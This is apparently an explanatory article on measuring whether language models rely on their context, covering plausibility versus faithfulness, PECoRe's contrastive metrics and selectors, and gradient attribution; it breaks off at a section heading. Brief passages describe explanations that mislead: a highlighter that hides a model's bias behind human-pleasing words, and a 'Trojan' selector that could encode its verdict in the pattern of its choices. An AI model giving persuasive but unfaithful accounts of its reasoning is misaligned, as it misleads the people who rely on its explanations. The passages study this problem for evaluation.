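# Measuring whether language models rely on the context they are given: plausible and faithful explanations

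## Context use, plausibility and faithfulness: the basic ideas

A language model is a program that continues text. Much of the text it works from is context, meaning material supplied in addition to the user's question, such as documents that a search system retrieved, earlier turns of a conversation, or the preceding sentences of a text it has to translate. Researchers who study context reliance ask whether a model's output depended on the context, which words of the output did, and which parts of the context those words depended on.

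Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Germany and supplies a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin." The model answers "Berlin", which is correct and agrees with the document. But the model almost certainly learned this fact in training and could have given the same answer without the document, so you can't tell from the answer whether the model used the document. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, Sun (2026) points out that in reasoning tasks generally, a model can answer correctly without using the passages it was meant to use, and the answer will look the same.

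The next step is to remove the document and ask the question again. If the model now answers "Munich", the document made a difference. If it answers "Berlin" again, it can answer without the document, but it may still have used the document the first time. A stronger test is to replace "Berlin" with "Hamburg" in the document and see whether the answer changes. But this shows what the model does with a document that contradicts its training, which may differ from what it does with one that agrees.

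### Tokens, probabilities and attribution scores

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce text, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a decoding procedure picks one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to its input. The next-token probability distribution is the full set of probabilities at one step. It depends on the input and on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can produce from its parameters without the context.

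Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, introduced PECoRe, a method for finding context use in generated text, and their notation is convenient. Write $x$ for the question, $C$ for the context and $y_{<i}$ for the tokens the model has already produced. The two distributions to compare at step $i$ are then

$$P_{\text{ctx}} = P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}, C) \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{no-ctx}} = P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

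Adding context can change a model's probabilities without changing its answer. In an invented example, a model might give "Berlin" a probability of 0.90 without a document and 0.99 with it, when the rest of the input is the same. Sarti and colleagues note that such differences are likely even when the predicted token stays the same, so the probabilities can provide evidence of context use that the answer alone does not. Almost any added text will shift the probabilities a little, however, so we still have to decide how large a shift should count.

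A shift in the distribution does not show which part of the document is responsible. To estimate this, most methods give each input token an attribution score. Sun writes the scores as a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the estimated importance of the $i$-th input token to the prediction. Some methods delete or mask a token and measure how the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each token's numerical representation, or attention weights, which the model itself uses to weight one token against another. Researchers often display the scores as a heat-map, with the important words in stronger colours, or highlight only the top few words.

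A heat-map over the input estimates which parts of it influenced the model, and the estimate may be wrong.

### Two standards for an explanation

Most later work relies on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either property without the other. Both terms are older than the paper, but Jacovi and Goldberg found that many authors confused them or evaluated one without naming it.

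An explanation can be both plausible and faithful. For example, when a model answers "Berlin", a heat-map might mark the word "Berlin" in the document. This explanation is plausible because any reader would look there. If the model answers "Hamburg" after someone replaces that word with "Hamburg", there is good reason to think the explanation is also faithful, meaning that the model did rely on the marked word.

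A faithful explanation can also look wrong. Sarti and colleagues ask why a model would choose "has" over "have" in the sentence "A report about the Impressionists has won the writing competition". A grammarian would point to "report", the singular noun that the verb agrees with. The model may instead rely on the opening "A", since that article must introduce a singular noun and may have appeared near "has" more often than "report" did in the training data. If so, a heat-map that marks "A" would be faithful, but it would fail a comparison with the grammarian's choice.

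*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a follow-up paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), describes the opposite case. In its imagined example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. A model wrongly classifies the review as negative because it associates the word "Iran" with negative reviews; if the word were "Hawaii", the model would classify the review as positive. But the part of the system that picks the highlight learned to imitate human highlights, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It therefore highlights "disappointed", and the reader mistakes the model's prejudice for an innocent misreading.

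An explanation can be neither plausible nor faithful. For example, a heat-map that marks commas and full stops at random would convince nobody, and it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The next argument uses this example.

### Why human approval is the wrong test

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations for a system to learn from. A human judge gives an opinion about how a sensible reasoner would have decided, which is a judgement of plausibility.

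They extend the argument to human-provided gold labels, the answers that annotators mark as correct. An explanation method has to work on a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, but a test built on gold labels favours explanations of what the model should have done. An explanation of a wrong answer can still be faithful. If the model in the opening example answers "Bonn" because an old document in its context names Bonn, an explanation that marks "Bonn" is a good one.

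A less direct approach would measure whether explanations help people do their job, for instance deciding when to trust a model. Jacovi and Goldberg give a fictional counterexample in which a system shows a heat-map with every answer. The heat-map marks random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is incorrect. Users find the first kind more convincing, so they accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Their performance improves even though every heat-map is false by design. The benefit comes entirely from a correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right, and any such correlation, however small, will produce some benefit. A user study can therefore establish that explanations are useful, which may be all a particular buyer wants to know, but not that they are faithful.

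The confusion does the most harm when an explanation is plausible but false. In the 2020 paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. A convincing explanation may lead the judge to rely on grounds that played no part in the prediction, whereas an obviously bad one would at least put the judge on guard. The follow-up paper adds that whoever gives an explanation may want to persuade, while the person receiving it wants to understand the decision, including when the decision is wrong. It concludes that building systems to pursue plausibility is an ethical issue as well as a technical one.

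More recent evidence suggests that the worry is practical. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2026 experiments in which people often found a language model's explanations of its own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

If human approval can't show whether an explanation is faithful, the test has to involve the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg grouped the tests then in use by their underlying assumptions, without endorsing those assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. The second is that a single model makes similar predictions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third, which underlies heat-maps, is that some parts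 of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. The simplest test relies on this third assumption, and is to erase the words that the heat-map marks as important and see whether the output changes.

All of these are better at refuting an explanation method than at supporting one. One counterexample shows that a method is not always faithful, and researchers kept finding counterexamples for both attention weights and gradient methods. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue indefinitely, because an explanation only approximates what the model did and loses information, so the two will differ on some inputs. This argument is a little hasty, since a summary can leave things out without being false. But the record of failures supports the practical conclusion that a yes-or-no standard would reject every method and so wouldn't help anyone choose between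 them.

They proposed grading faithfulness instead, either by model and task or by input. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions. Or it might be faithful enough on certain inputs, so that a user could trust its explanation of a particular decision even though the method fails elsewhere. They left the exact measures open. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns a technique for describing in words what a model is doing, adopts both the distinction and the graded view. It adds the condition that a check must be able to refute the explanation, since otherwise almost any explanation will pass.

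Even a highly faithful explanation is not necessarily a good one. Some systems have two parts, a selector that picks words from the input and a predictor that sees only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input. But the selector could in principle encode its own verdict in the pattern of selection, for example by marking words near the start of a review for "positive" and near the end for "negative", and the predictor could decode the signal without regard to what the words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. They trained a separate classifier to recover the system's decision from the pattern alone, with the words removed. On film reviews, where guessing would score 50%, it reached 69% for one selection method, published in 2016, and 54% for another, from 2020. This shows that nothing in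 the design prevents the predictors from using such a signal, though, as Jacovi and Goldberg say, it does not prove that they did. If a highlight did work this way, a user who read it for its words would learn nothing from it.

### "Faithful" to the model or to the source

"Faithful" has a different meaning in work on summarisation and retrieval, where an answer is faithful if the supplied text supports it. FaithEval, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues published in 2025, uses this meaning. It tests whether a model keeps to its context even when the context is false, such as a passage in which the moon is made of marshmallows.

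One sense of faithfulness can hold without the other. If the document names Berlin and the model answers "Berlin" from memory, the answer is faithful to the source, but an explanation that credits the document is unfaithful to the model. If the document wrongly names Hamburg and the model still answers "Berlin", the answer is unfaithful to the source, but the explanation "the model disregarded the document" is faithful to the model. When Sarti and colleagues discuss how summarisation systems should use their input, they write "appropriate" instead, and a footnote gives the ambiguous use of "faithfulness" as the reason. Other terms do not help much, since authors have also used "fidelity", "completeness", "transparency" and "accountability" for roughly the same property. It is simplest to reserve "faithfulness" for the relation between an explanation and a model, and to describe an answer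 as supported by its source.

"Attribution" similarly has two meanings, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports the output, while a contributive attribution identifies a source that influenced it.

Worledge and colleagues define both kinds of evaluator as functions that take a stretch of output and a source and return a score. The corroborative evaluator returns 1 if the source corroborates the output and 0 otherwise, where "corroborates" may mean that the source contains the same words, that the output paraphrases it, or that the output follows logically from it. This score does not depend on which model produced the output. The contributive evaluator returns a number between 0 and 1 for how important the source is to a particular model,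 based on what would have happened without that source. Worledge and colleagues define it for training data, so the comparison is with a model that never trained on the source. In an appendix, they note that one can also ask what the model would have produced if the source had not been in the context.

One way to compare the actual case with the counterfactual one is by the loss, which measures how improbable the output is under the model. The other is by whether the output's meaning changes, so switching from "3,475 kilometers" to "3,475,000 meters" for the diameter of the moon counts as no change. With the invented figures above, the document about Germany fully corroborates the answer. It contributed nothing by meaning, because the model outputs "Berlin" either way, but it contributed something by loss, because the probability rose from 0.90 to 0.99. So "Did the answer come from the document?"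 has at least three reasonable readings, and their answers differ even in this very simple case.

A reader who sees a footnote after a sentence may think the model got the sentence from the cited source. The usual checks on citations are corroborative, meaning they test whether the source supports the sentence. A model can pass them by answering from parametric knowledge and then finding a document that agrees, which researchers call post-rationalisation.

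### The distinction in 2026

The definitions have changed little since 2020. Sun uses plausibility and faithfulness in much the same sense as then and adds a third property, utility, which is whether an explanation helps a user reach a goal such as making a more accurate decision. This gives user studies a distinct role. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue for something close to utility, which they call actionability. Because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, they hold that actionability complements faithfulness and does not replace it. They also argue that plausibility is less simple than it looks. A doctor may reject a medical explanation that a layperson finds convincing, and two competent annotators may give different good reasons for the same verdict, so agreement with a single human reference is a crude measure of plausibility.

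Most of the present disagreement concerns how to measure faithfulness. Sun notes that every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. To see how tests can conflict, suppose a document names Berlin in two sentences, the model relies on the document, and an explanation highlights only one of those sentences. The model gives the same answer when it sees only the highlighted sentence, which counts in the highlight's favour. But it also gives that answer when the highlighted sentence is deleted, because the other sentence remains, and this counts against the highlight. Shanklin and colleagues conclude from such conflicts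 that the general requirement of faithfulness is incompletely specified, and that anyone who runs a test has to justify its assumption about what the explanation means.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the assumptions from 2020 hold for large language models at all. The same model can give different outputs for the same input on different runs, and removing a comma can change a prediction. A model may also disregard its input and answer from internal knowledge. For example, it may keep predicting a sentiment even when the input no longer contains any of the words that expressed it. This is a serious problem for tests that delete words, because the output stays the same whichever words the explanation marked. They grant that the result can also be read as evidence that an explanation crediting those words was unfaithful, which is the more relevant reading for measuring whether a model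 relied on its context.

If we ask a model whether it used the document, its reply is another explanation, probably a plausible one, whose faithfulness is unknown. The model generates this reply by the same process as any other text, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that it has no access to information about how it arrived at the earlier answer.

### Detect, trace, check

The remaining option is to measure context use from outside, in three steps. The first is to detect which generated tokens depended on the context by comparing the probability distributions with and without it. Tokens whose distributions change markedly are context-sensitive. The second is to trace each of these tokens back to the parts of the context that influenced it, called its contextual cues, using attribution scores. PECoRe consists of these two steps. The third is to check the cues for plausibility, by comparing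 them with those that people would mark, and for faithfulness, by changing the input to see whether the model behaves as the cues imply.

Detection comes before tracing because attribution methods return scores for any token, including one that the document didn't influence. Tracing without detection can therefore show an influence that doesn't exist. Sarti and colleagues had a further reason. Earlier studies of text generation usually started from a word the researchers had picked by hand, such as the verb in the sentence about the Impressionists, which limited them to the kinds of dependence they already had in mind. The check comes after tracing because it needs a specific claim to test. "The model wrote 'Berlin' because of the last word in the document's first sentence" is easier to refute than "The model used the document."

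## Finding the generated words that depend on the context

PECoRe's first step, context-sensitive token identification, takes a text that a model generated with context and picks out the tokens that depended on that context. Sarti and colleagues developed it in 2023 for machine translation, where the right wording often depends on earlier sentences, and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2024. French, for example, has two words for "they". "Elles" refers to women or to things with feminine names, and "ils" covers everything else, including mixed groups. In one of the paper's examples, a model given the preceding sentences translates a question as "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" ("Are they at the hotel?"). Without those sentences, the same model produces "Ils sont à l'hôtel?"

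### Scoring the same text twice

Comparing these two translations token by token would not work. The first token is "Sont" in one and "Ils" in the other, so a difference in probability there could reflect word order as much as the pronoun.

PECoRe therefore keeps the text fixed. The model first generates a translation with the context, using any decoding procedure. It then processes the same translation without the context, by forced decoding. At every position, it computes a distribution for the next token from the original translation up to that point, regardless of which tokens it would have generated itself. This gives a pair of distributions, $P_{\text{ctx}}$ and $P_{\text{no-ctx}}$, at every position. After "Sont-", for instance, the model would continue with "elles" with the context and "ils" without it. A contrastive metric reduces each pair to a single number, and a selector turns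 the numbers into yes-or-no labels.

The fixed text is the model's own output and not a human reference translation, although reference translations are the usual standard in this field. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) showed in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* that a model's probabilities for human-written text can be a poor guide to what it generates. They gave English–German translation models a correct translation and a copy with a deliberate error, and recorded which of the two each model gave the higher probability. One of the errors replaced a random noun with "Ding", the German for "thing", which translation models hardly ever do. When the correct version was a human translation, small models trained on the output of larger ones gave it the higher probability only 94.7% of the time. Taken at face value, this would suggest that they write "Ding" for about one noun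 in twenty. When the correct version came from a commercial translation system, the figure was 98.7%. For leaving out a clause, which is a real weakness of such models, the same change raised the figure from 71.3% to 86.3%.

Vamvas and Sennrich also measured how much each kind of text differed from the models' own output. They subtracted the log-probability per token of the test sentence from that of the model's own best translation. In the "Ding" test, the average gap for the small models was 2.5 for human translations and 0.7 for machine translations. The gap is zero by definition for the model's own output, provided the decoding is the same.

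The same concern arises when one model's answers are run through another. In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which extends PECoRe to citations, Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) used published answers with human annotations. They kept only the 1,144 of 4,720 test cases in which the original model produced the published answer again. They could have kept the rest by forcing the answers through another open model, but that model would not naturally have given those answers, so its use of context would be weak evidence of how they arose.

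The context also has to be the only thing that differs between the two runs. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* that if one model translates with context and another without, their translations may differ because of the models' architecture, training or even random seeds. They trained a single model on varying amounts of context so that it could do both. Sarti and colleagues did the same, fine-tuning each of their three translation models (two from the OpusMT family and the multilingual mBART-50) on zero to four preceding sentences.

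A modern chat model can usually answer with or without a document. But if the prompt without the document still contains the words "according to the document below", the model is responding to a confusing instruction as well as to a missing text. Inseq, a software library that contains the current implementation of PECoRe, lets the user write a separate template for the prompt without context.

### The contrastive metrics

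Suppose that after "Sont-" the model gives "elles" a probability of 0.80 with the context, "ils" 0.15 and all other tokens together 0.05. Without the context, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. These figures are invented. Write $p$ for the probability of the generated token with the context and $q$ for its probability without it. The simplest metric is the probability difference:

$$P_{\text{diff}} = p - q = 0.80 - 0.10 = 0.70.$$

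The likelihood ratio measures relative change:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{p}{p + q} = \frac{0.80}{0.90} \approx 0.89.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that the context made no difference to the token. Sarti and colleagues took it from contrastive conditioning, which Vamvas and Sennrich published in 2021 to test how translation systems resolve ambiguous words. Contrastive conditioning scores one fixed translation under two different inputs, and PECoRe's whole detection step is adapted from it.

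The third metric has its origin in the work of Fernandes and colleagues. They first defined a measure for a whole test set, conditional cross-mutual information, which is the average amount by which the context raises the log-probability of the translation. Their 2021 experiments on English–German and English–French showed that most of the gain came from the first one or two sentences of context. But an average over a test set does not show which words benefited. A follow-up from the same group, *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021), introduced a version for single words, pointwise contextual cross-mutual information or P-CXMI:

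$$\text{P-CXMI} = -\log \frac{q}{p} = \log \frac{p}{q} = \log 8 \approx 2.08.$$

This is positive when the context makes the word more likely. Sarti and colleagues print the formula with the fraction inverted, as $-\log(p/q)$, which would give −2.08 for "elles". Their selector picks out high scores, so this version would find the words that the context made less likely. It is probably a misprint, because P-CXMI agreed well with human annotators on the sentences that needed context, but anyone who implements the metric from the PECoRe paper should use the original sign.

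In the follow-up, the group trained small models to translate TED talks from English into 14 languages, scored every word of the human translations with P-CXMI, and read through the words with the highest scores. They found pronouns, levels of formality and terms that have to stay the same throughout a document, all of which researchers already tested for. They also found a phenomenon that researchers had not tested for, the choice between verb forms such as the several past tenses of Spanish. PECoRe applies the metric to the model's own text instead of human translations.

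P-CXMI and the likelihood ratio always rank tokens in the same order, since each can be calculated from the other. They can still lead to different labels, because an average of ratios between 0 and 1 behaves differently from an average of logarithms, which have no upper limit.

All three metrics use only the probability of the generated token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses the whole distribution:

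$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{ctx}} \,\|\, P_{\text{no-ctx}}) = \sum_{v} P_{\text{ctx}}(v) \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Each term is the log ratio of one candidate multiplied by its probability with the context. As *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, puts it, the KL divergence is therefore the expected gain in log-probability when the context returns. In the example, the log ratios are 2.08 for "elles", −1.67 for "ils" and −0.69 for the rest, so the divergence is

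$$0.80 \times 2.08 - 0.15 \times 1.67 - 0.05 \times 0.69 \approx 1.38 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. This treats "other" as a single token. Splitting it into the thousands of tokens it stands for could raise the result but not lower it.

The metrics can disagree sharply, as some further invented cases show.

| Case | Difference | Likelihood ratio | Log ratio | KL |
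|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model generates "elles" | 0.70 | 0.89 | 2.08 | 1.38 |
| Same distributions, but the model generates "ils" | −0.65 | 0.16 | −1.67 | 1.38 |
| The generated word stays at 0.50, while one rival falls from 0.45 to 0.05 and another rises from 0.05 to 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.88 |
| The model generates a rare word, whose probability the context raised from 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 0.01 |

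A model that picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities will sometimes write "ils" even though the context favours "elles". The KL divergence is the same whichever word the model picks, because it describes the position and not the word. A high KL score therefore means that the context changed what the model was likely to write, not that it supported the word the model wrote. Sarti and colleagues included KL with the third case in mind, since they suspected that context might affect more than the most likely token. In the fourth case, the log ratio is higher than for "elles", although the distribution has hardly changed. Compared with annotators' judgements, KL did at least as well as the single-token metrics, and it is now the default in Inseq.

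KL has two drawbacks. It is asymmetric, so swapping the two distributions in the example gives 1.20 instead of 1.38. It also has no upper limit, so a token that is nearly impossible without the context can produce a very large score. Some recent work instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which calculates the KL divergence of each distribution from the average of the two, then takes the mean of the results. It is 0.28 in the example and can never exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares prompts that reveal the user's identity with neutral ones, uses it because it is symmetric, bounded and stable when the distributions barely overlap. In the high-divergence samples that the researchers inspected, twenty tokens accounted for over 90% of the total divergence, out of vocabularies of 33,000 or more, so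 an example with three candidates is more realistic than it looks.

The last metric that Sarti and colleagues tried, relative context saliency, works differently. It uses gradients to estimate how strongly each input token affects the probability difference, and then calculates the context's share of the total:

$$\nabla_{\text{ctx}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} \left\| \nabla_c P_{\text{diff}} \right\|}{\sum_{t} \left\| \nabla_t P_{\text{diff}} \right\|},$$

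where $c$ runs over the context tokens, $t$ runs over all input tokens, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of the gradient vector. If the lengths add up to 3 for the context and 5 for the whole input, the score is 0.6. The probabilities of "elles" and "ils" are not enough to calculate it. It did poorly against the annotators, and there is a plausible reason. A share does not reveal the size of the thing that it is a share of, so the context can have 60% of the influence on a difference that is itself close to zero.

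### What a high or low score means

The model, the question and the prefix are the same in both runs, so any difference between the distributions is due to the context. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) applies this argument to models that handle images as well as text. It runs one model over the same answer with and without additional visual material, and finds high KL on words such as "left", "bench" and "2019" and almost none on function words. This makes sense when the context supplies facts, but function words such as "elles" can also depend on the context, so they shouldn't be skipped in general.

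The context's contribution may still be fairly superficial. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) restates a 2025 finding that a token tends to become more probable simply by appearing in the context. We should therefore expect a generated word that also occurs in the document to have a positive log ratio on average, even if the model did not use what the document says. A large score is better evidence of use than a small positive one, but the metric cannot distinguish repetition from understanding.

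Low scores are ambiguous too. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to decide during generation how far to trust the context. It notes that similar distributions with and without the context are consistent with an uninformative context but do not prove it, because the model may be equally uncertain both times. The model may also be confident both times. If a document about Germany raises the probability of "Berlin" from 0.90 to 0.99, the KL divergence is only about 0.07, even though the document states the answer.

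### Turning scores into labels

In their controlled experiments, Sarti and colleagues used what they call a naive selector. It labels a token context-sensitive if its score is more than one standard deviation above the mean for that sentence. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. For a sentence of $n$ tokens with scores $m_1, \dots, m_n$, the threshold is

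$$m^* = \bar{m} + \lambda\sigma, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - \bar{m})^2},$$

with $\lambda = 1$. Suppose the six tokens "Sont-", "elles", "à", "l'", "hôtel" and "?" have KL scores of 0.02, 1.38, 0.05, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02. The mean is about 0.27 and the standard deviation 0.50, so the threshold is about 0.77. Only "elles" exceeds it, which is the right answer.

This rule needs no annotated data and adapts to each sentence, but it measures how much a token stands out from the others in the sentence, not how much it depended on the context. Dividing all six scores by a thousand shrinks the threshold by the same factor, so the rule still selects "elles", now with a score of 0.00138. A score that small corresponds to one token's probability rising from about 0.78 to 0.80 at the expense of a single rival. The rule therefore assigns the same labels even when the model hardly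 used the context.

The opposite failure occurs when most of a sentence depends on the context. If four tokens score 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.43 and the threshold is 1.18, so the rule selects nothing. Cantelli's inequality implies that fewer than half of any set of scores can lie more than one standard deviation above their mean. The rule would therefore label fewer than half of the tokens in an answer copied word for word from a document, even if the model would have written none of them without the document.

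A higher threshold makes this worse. Sarti and colleagues used two standard deviations when they applied PECoRe to unannotated Wikipedia sentences, to concentrate on the most striking cases. By the same inequality, fewer than a fifth of the scores can then exceed the threshold, so no token can exceed it in a sentence of five tokens or fewer. This matters little for long encyclopaedia sentences but a good deal for question answering, where the entire answer may be "Berlin". With a single token, the standard deviation is zero and the threshold equals the token's own score, so the token cannot exceed it whatever the value of $\lambda$. Qi and colleagues also select tokens that equal the threshold, so their version would always count a one-token answer as context-sensitive, however little the context mattered.

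The sample runs that Sarti and colleagues published with their code show the effect of the relative threshold. Both use the same short English passage about a stolen cow, which ends with "Sadly, we could not foresee it would disappear." In one run, a small OpusMT model translates "it" as "il", and the selector labels "il" because its score of 0.412 is above the threshold of 0.14. The model writes the same sentence without the context, but the label is still valid because the probabilities shifted. In the other run, mBART-50 translates "it" as "elle", to agree with the French word for "cow". Without the context, it avoids the pronoun and writes "sa disparition" ("its disappearance"). Yet the selector labels an apostrophe instead of "elle". The apostrophe scores 3.505 because the model copied the curved apostrophes of the preceding French sentences, where it would otherwise have used straight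 ones. This score helps to raise the threshold to 1.08, so "elle" could have scored twice as much as "il" and still not been labelled.

Inseq keeps the rule of one standard deviation as its default and can also limit the selection to the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. This limit applies after the threshold, so it can remove tokens but cannot add back any that the threshold excluded. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) applies the same threshold in practice. It runs PECoRe with KL on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and uses the result to decide which sentences of a retrieved passage to keep.

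The main alternative is a fixed threshold set in advance. It would select nothing in the sentence with tiny scores, all three high-scoring tokens in the sentence with scores 1, 1, 1 and 0, and a lone "Berlin" if its score were high enough. But the right threshold is hard to choose. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) looks for the shortest stretch of preceding text that gives the same distribution as the full text, within a fixed tolerance. A stricter tolerance makes more context appear necessary, and the mathematics doesn't determine the right value.

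Qi and colleagues used 142 annotated examples to find the threshold that agreed best with human annotators. They compared it with the relative threshold of one standard deviation on answers in five languages from a question-answering model based on mT5. In their better configuration, the calibrated threshold reached 86.7% agreement on average and the relative one 83.4%. That is a modest gain for the annotation required, and the threshold would need checking again for a new model or a new kind of text. The annotators also marked whether a document supported the answer, which is not the same as whether the model used it. A threshold tuned to their labels is therefore tuned to plausibility, and it may discard a token that depended on a document if the document looks irrelevant to a human reader.

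For most purposes, the scores are more informative than the labels. If a study reports only labels, readers can't tell whether the selected tokens scored 1.38 or 0.00138. Adding a minimum score to the relative rule would be an easy way to improve how it handles sentences that barely depend on their context, but it wouldn't help with sentences that depend on it throughout.

### What forced decoding hides

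Forced decoding gives the model its own earlier words, and some of those words carry information from the context. For one of the Wikipedia sentences, an OpusMT model with context writes "elles sont retournées à Paris entourées d'une foule" (they returned to Paris surrounded by a crowd). Without context, it writes "ils sont retournés à Paris entourés d'une foule". The second version is correct because "they" are the king and Madam Elizabeth, and French uses the masculine for mixed groups. With context, the model had linked the pronoun to the market women in the previous sentence. Three words differ between the versions, but once "elles" is in the prefix, French grammar requires the feminine endings of "retournées" and "entourées" whether or not the model has the context. At those positions, the distributions with and without context should be almost the same, and the scores close to zero.

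In an example from Sarti and colleagues, mBART-50 translated "goods" as the feminine "marchandises" without context and as the masculine "biens" with it, which changed a later participle from "taxées" to "taxés". PECoRe marked "biens" but not "taxés", because the participle doesn't depend directly on the context. This choice is defensible, since the list then contains only the words where the context entered the text, not the changes that followed from them. But the number of context-sensitive tokens understates how much of the text would have been different without the context.

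The gap can be large in long answers. Suppose a model copies a building's date from a document, reasons about it for a paragraph and then states the building's age. The age may score close to zero because it follows from the date in the model's own reasoning, even though the model could not have worked it out without the document. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, make a related criticism of attribution methods, that they link each generated token directly to the prompt and ignore influence that passed through earlier generated tokens. Their method, CAGE, assigns every earlier token a share of the influence on each new token and multiplies the shares along each path. If "elles" has a 0.9 share in "retournées", and the context has a 0.7 share in "elles", then the context has a 0.63 share in "retournées" through that path.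 On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters, CAGE improved several existing methods, with average gains of up to 40%. But it traces only tokens that someone has already chosen to explain, so it would not add "retournées" to PECoRe's list.

Inseq partly fixes this at the detection stage. The user can mark an earlier part of the output, such as a chain of reasoning, as context too, and the comparison then removes it along with the document. The building's age would now get a high score, but the score would reflect the document and the reasoning together. Because a model can produce reasoning from parametric knowledge alone, a high score would not necessarily mean that the model relied on the document.

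Forced decoding may also exaggerate the effect of the context. The model's own output is natural for the run with the context, but in the run without it, the model has to continue a text that it might never have written. Vamvas and Sennrich warned about this problem, though in the other half of the comparison. After several words that only the context could justify, the distribution without context may be odd simply because the prefix is odd, and this would account for some of the measured difference.

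## Tracing those words to the context with gradients and attention

PECoRe's second step, contextual cues imputation, looks for the parts of the context that influenced each context-sensitive token. Suppose the sentence before "Are they at the hotel?" is "The sisters phoned their father", and detection has picked out "elles" in the translation "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" Imputation then looks for the words in the earlier sentence that influenced the choice of "elles".

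1. Find the token that the model would write after "Sont-" without the context. Here it is "ils".
2. Choose a target, which is a single number expressing the difference that the context made at this position.
3. Score every input token by how strongly it affects the target.
4. Discard the scores of the question and the prefix, and apply a selector to the scores of the context tokens.
5. Pair each selected token with "elles".

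The result is a list of cue–target pairs, such as "sisters" with "elles". Step 1 needs no extra run of the model, because forced decoding has already produced the distribution without context. In translation, the context usually consists of the preceding sentences in the original language and the model's translations of them, and cues can come from either.

### What a gradient measures

A model represents each input token by an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The probability of "elles" depends smoothly on these numbers, so we can calculate how fast it changes when one number in the embedding of "sisters" changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. If increasing that number by 0.001 raises the probability by 0.0003, the rate is 0.3. The gradient for "sisters" is the list of these rates, one for each number in its embedding. A backward pass computes the gradients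 for all input tokens at once by working through the model's calculation from output to input. Training uses the same technique to adjust the model's parameters, but here the parameters stay fixed.

PECoRe reduces each token's gradient to a single score by taking its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared rates. Rates of 0.3 and −0.4 give a length of 0.5. A length is never negative, so the score does not show whether the token made "elles" more or less likely.

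This matters in one of the sample runs that Sarti and colleagues published with their code, where an OpusMT model translates "it" as "il" in the passage about a stolen cow. The selected cues are "cow" (1.524) and "animal" (1.472), both above the threshold of 0.71. Sarti and colleagues present this as a correct result, and both nouns refer to the thing that disappears. But the French word for "cow" is feminine, while the word for "animal" is masculine. "Animal" is therefore a good reason to write "il", but "cow" may have pushed the model towards "elle" and still received the higher score. Gradient × input, a variant that multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself, keeps a sign and would at least show if the two words had opposite effects.

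A gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, treat it as an approximation of the effect of erasing a token, which is a large change. The approximation can fail if a word's influence has levelled off, because slightly changing its embedding then has almost no effect, even though erasing the word would. Integrated gradients, a method that requires more computation, addresses this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.

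### Why "elles" rather than "ils"

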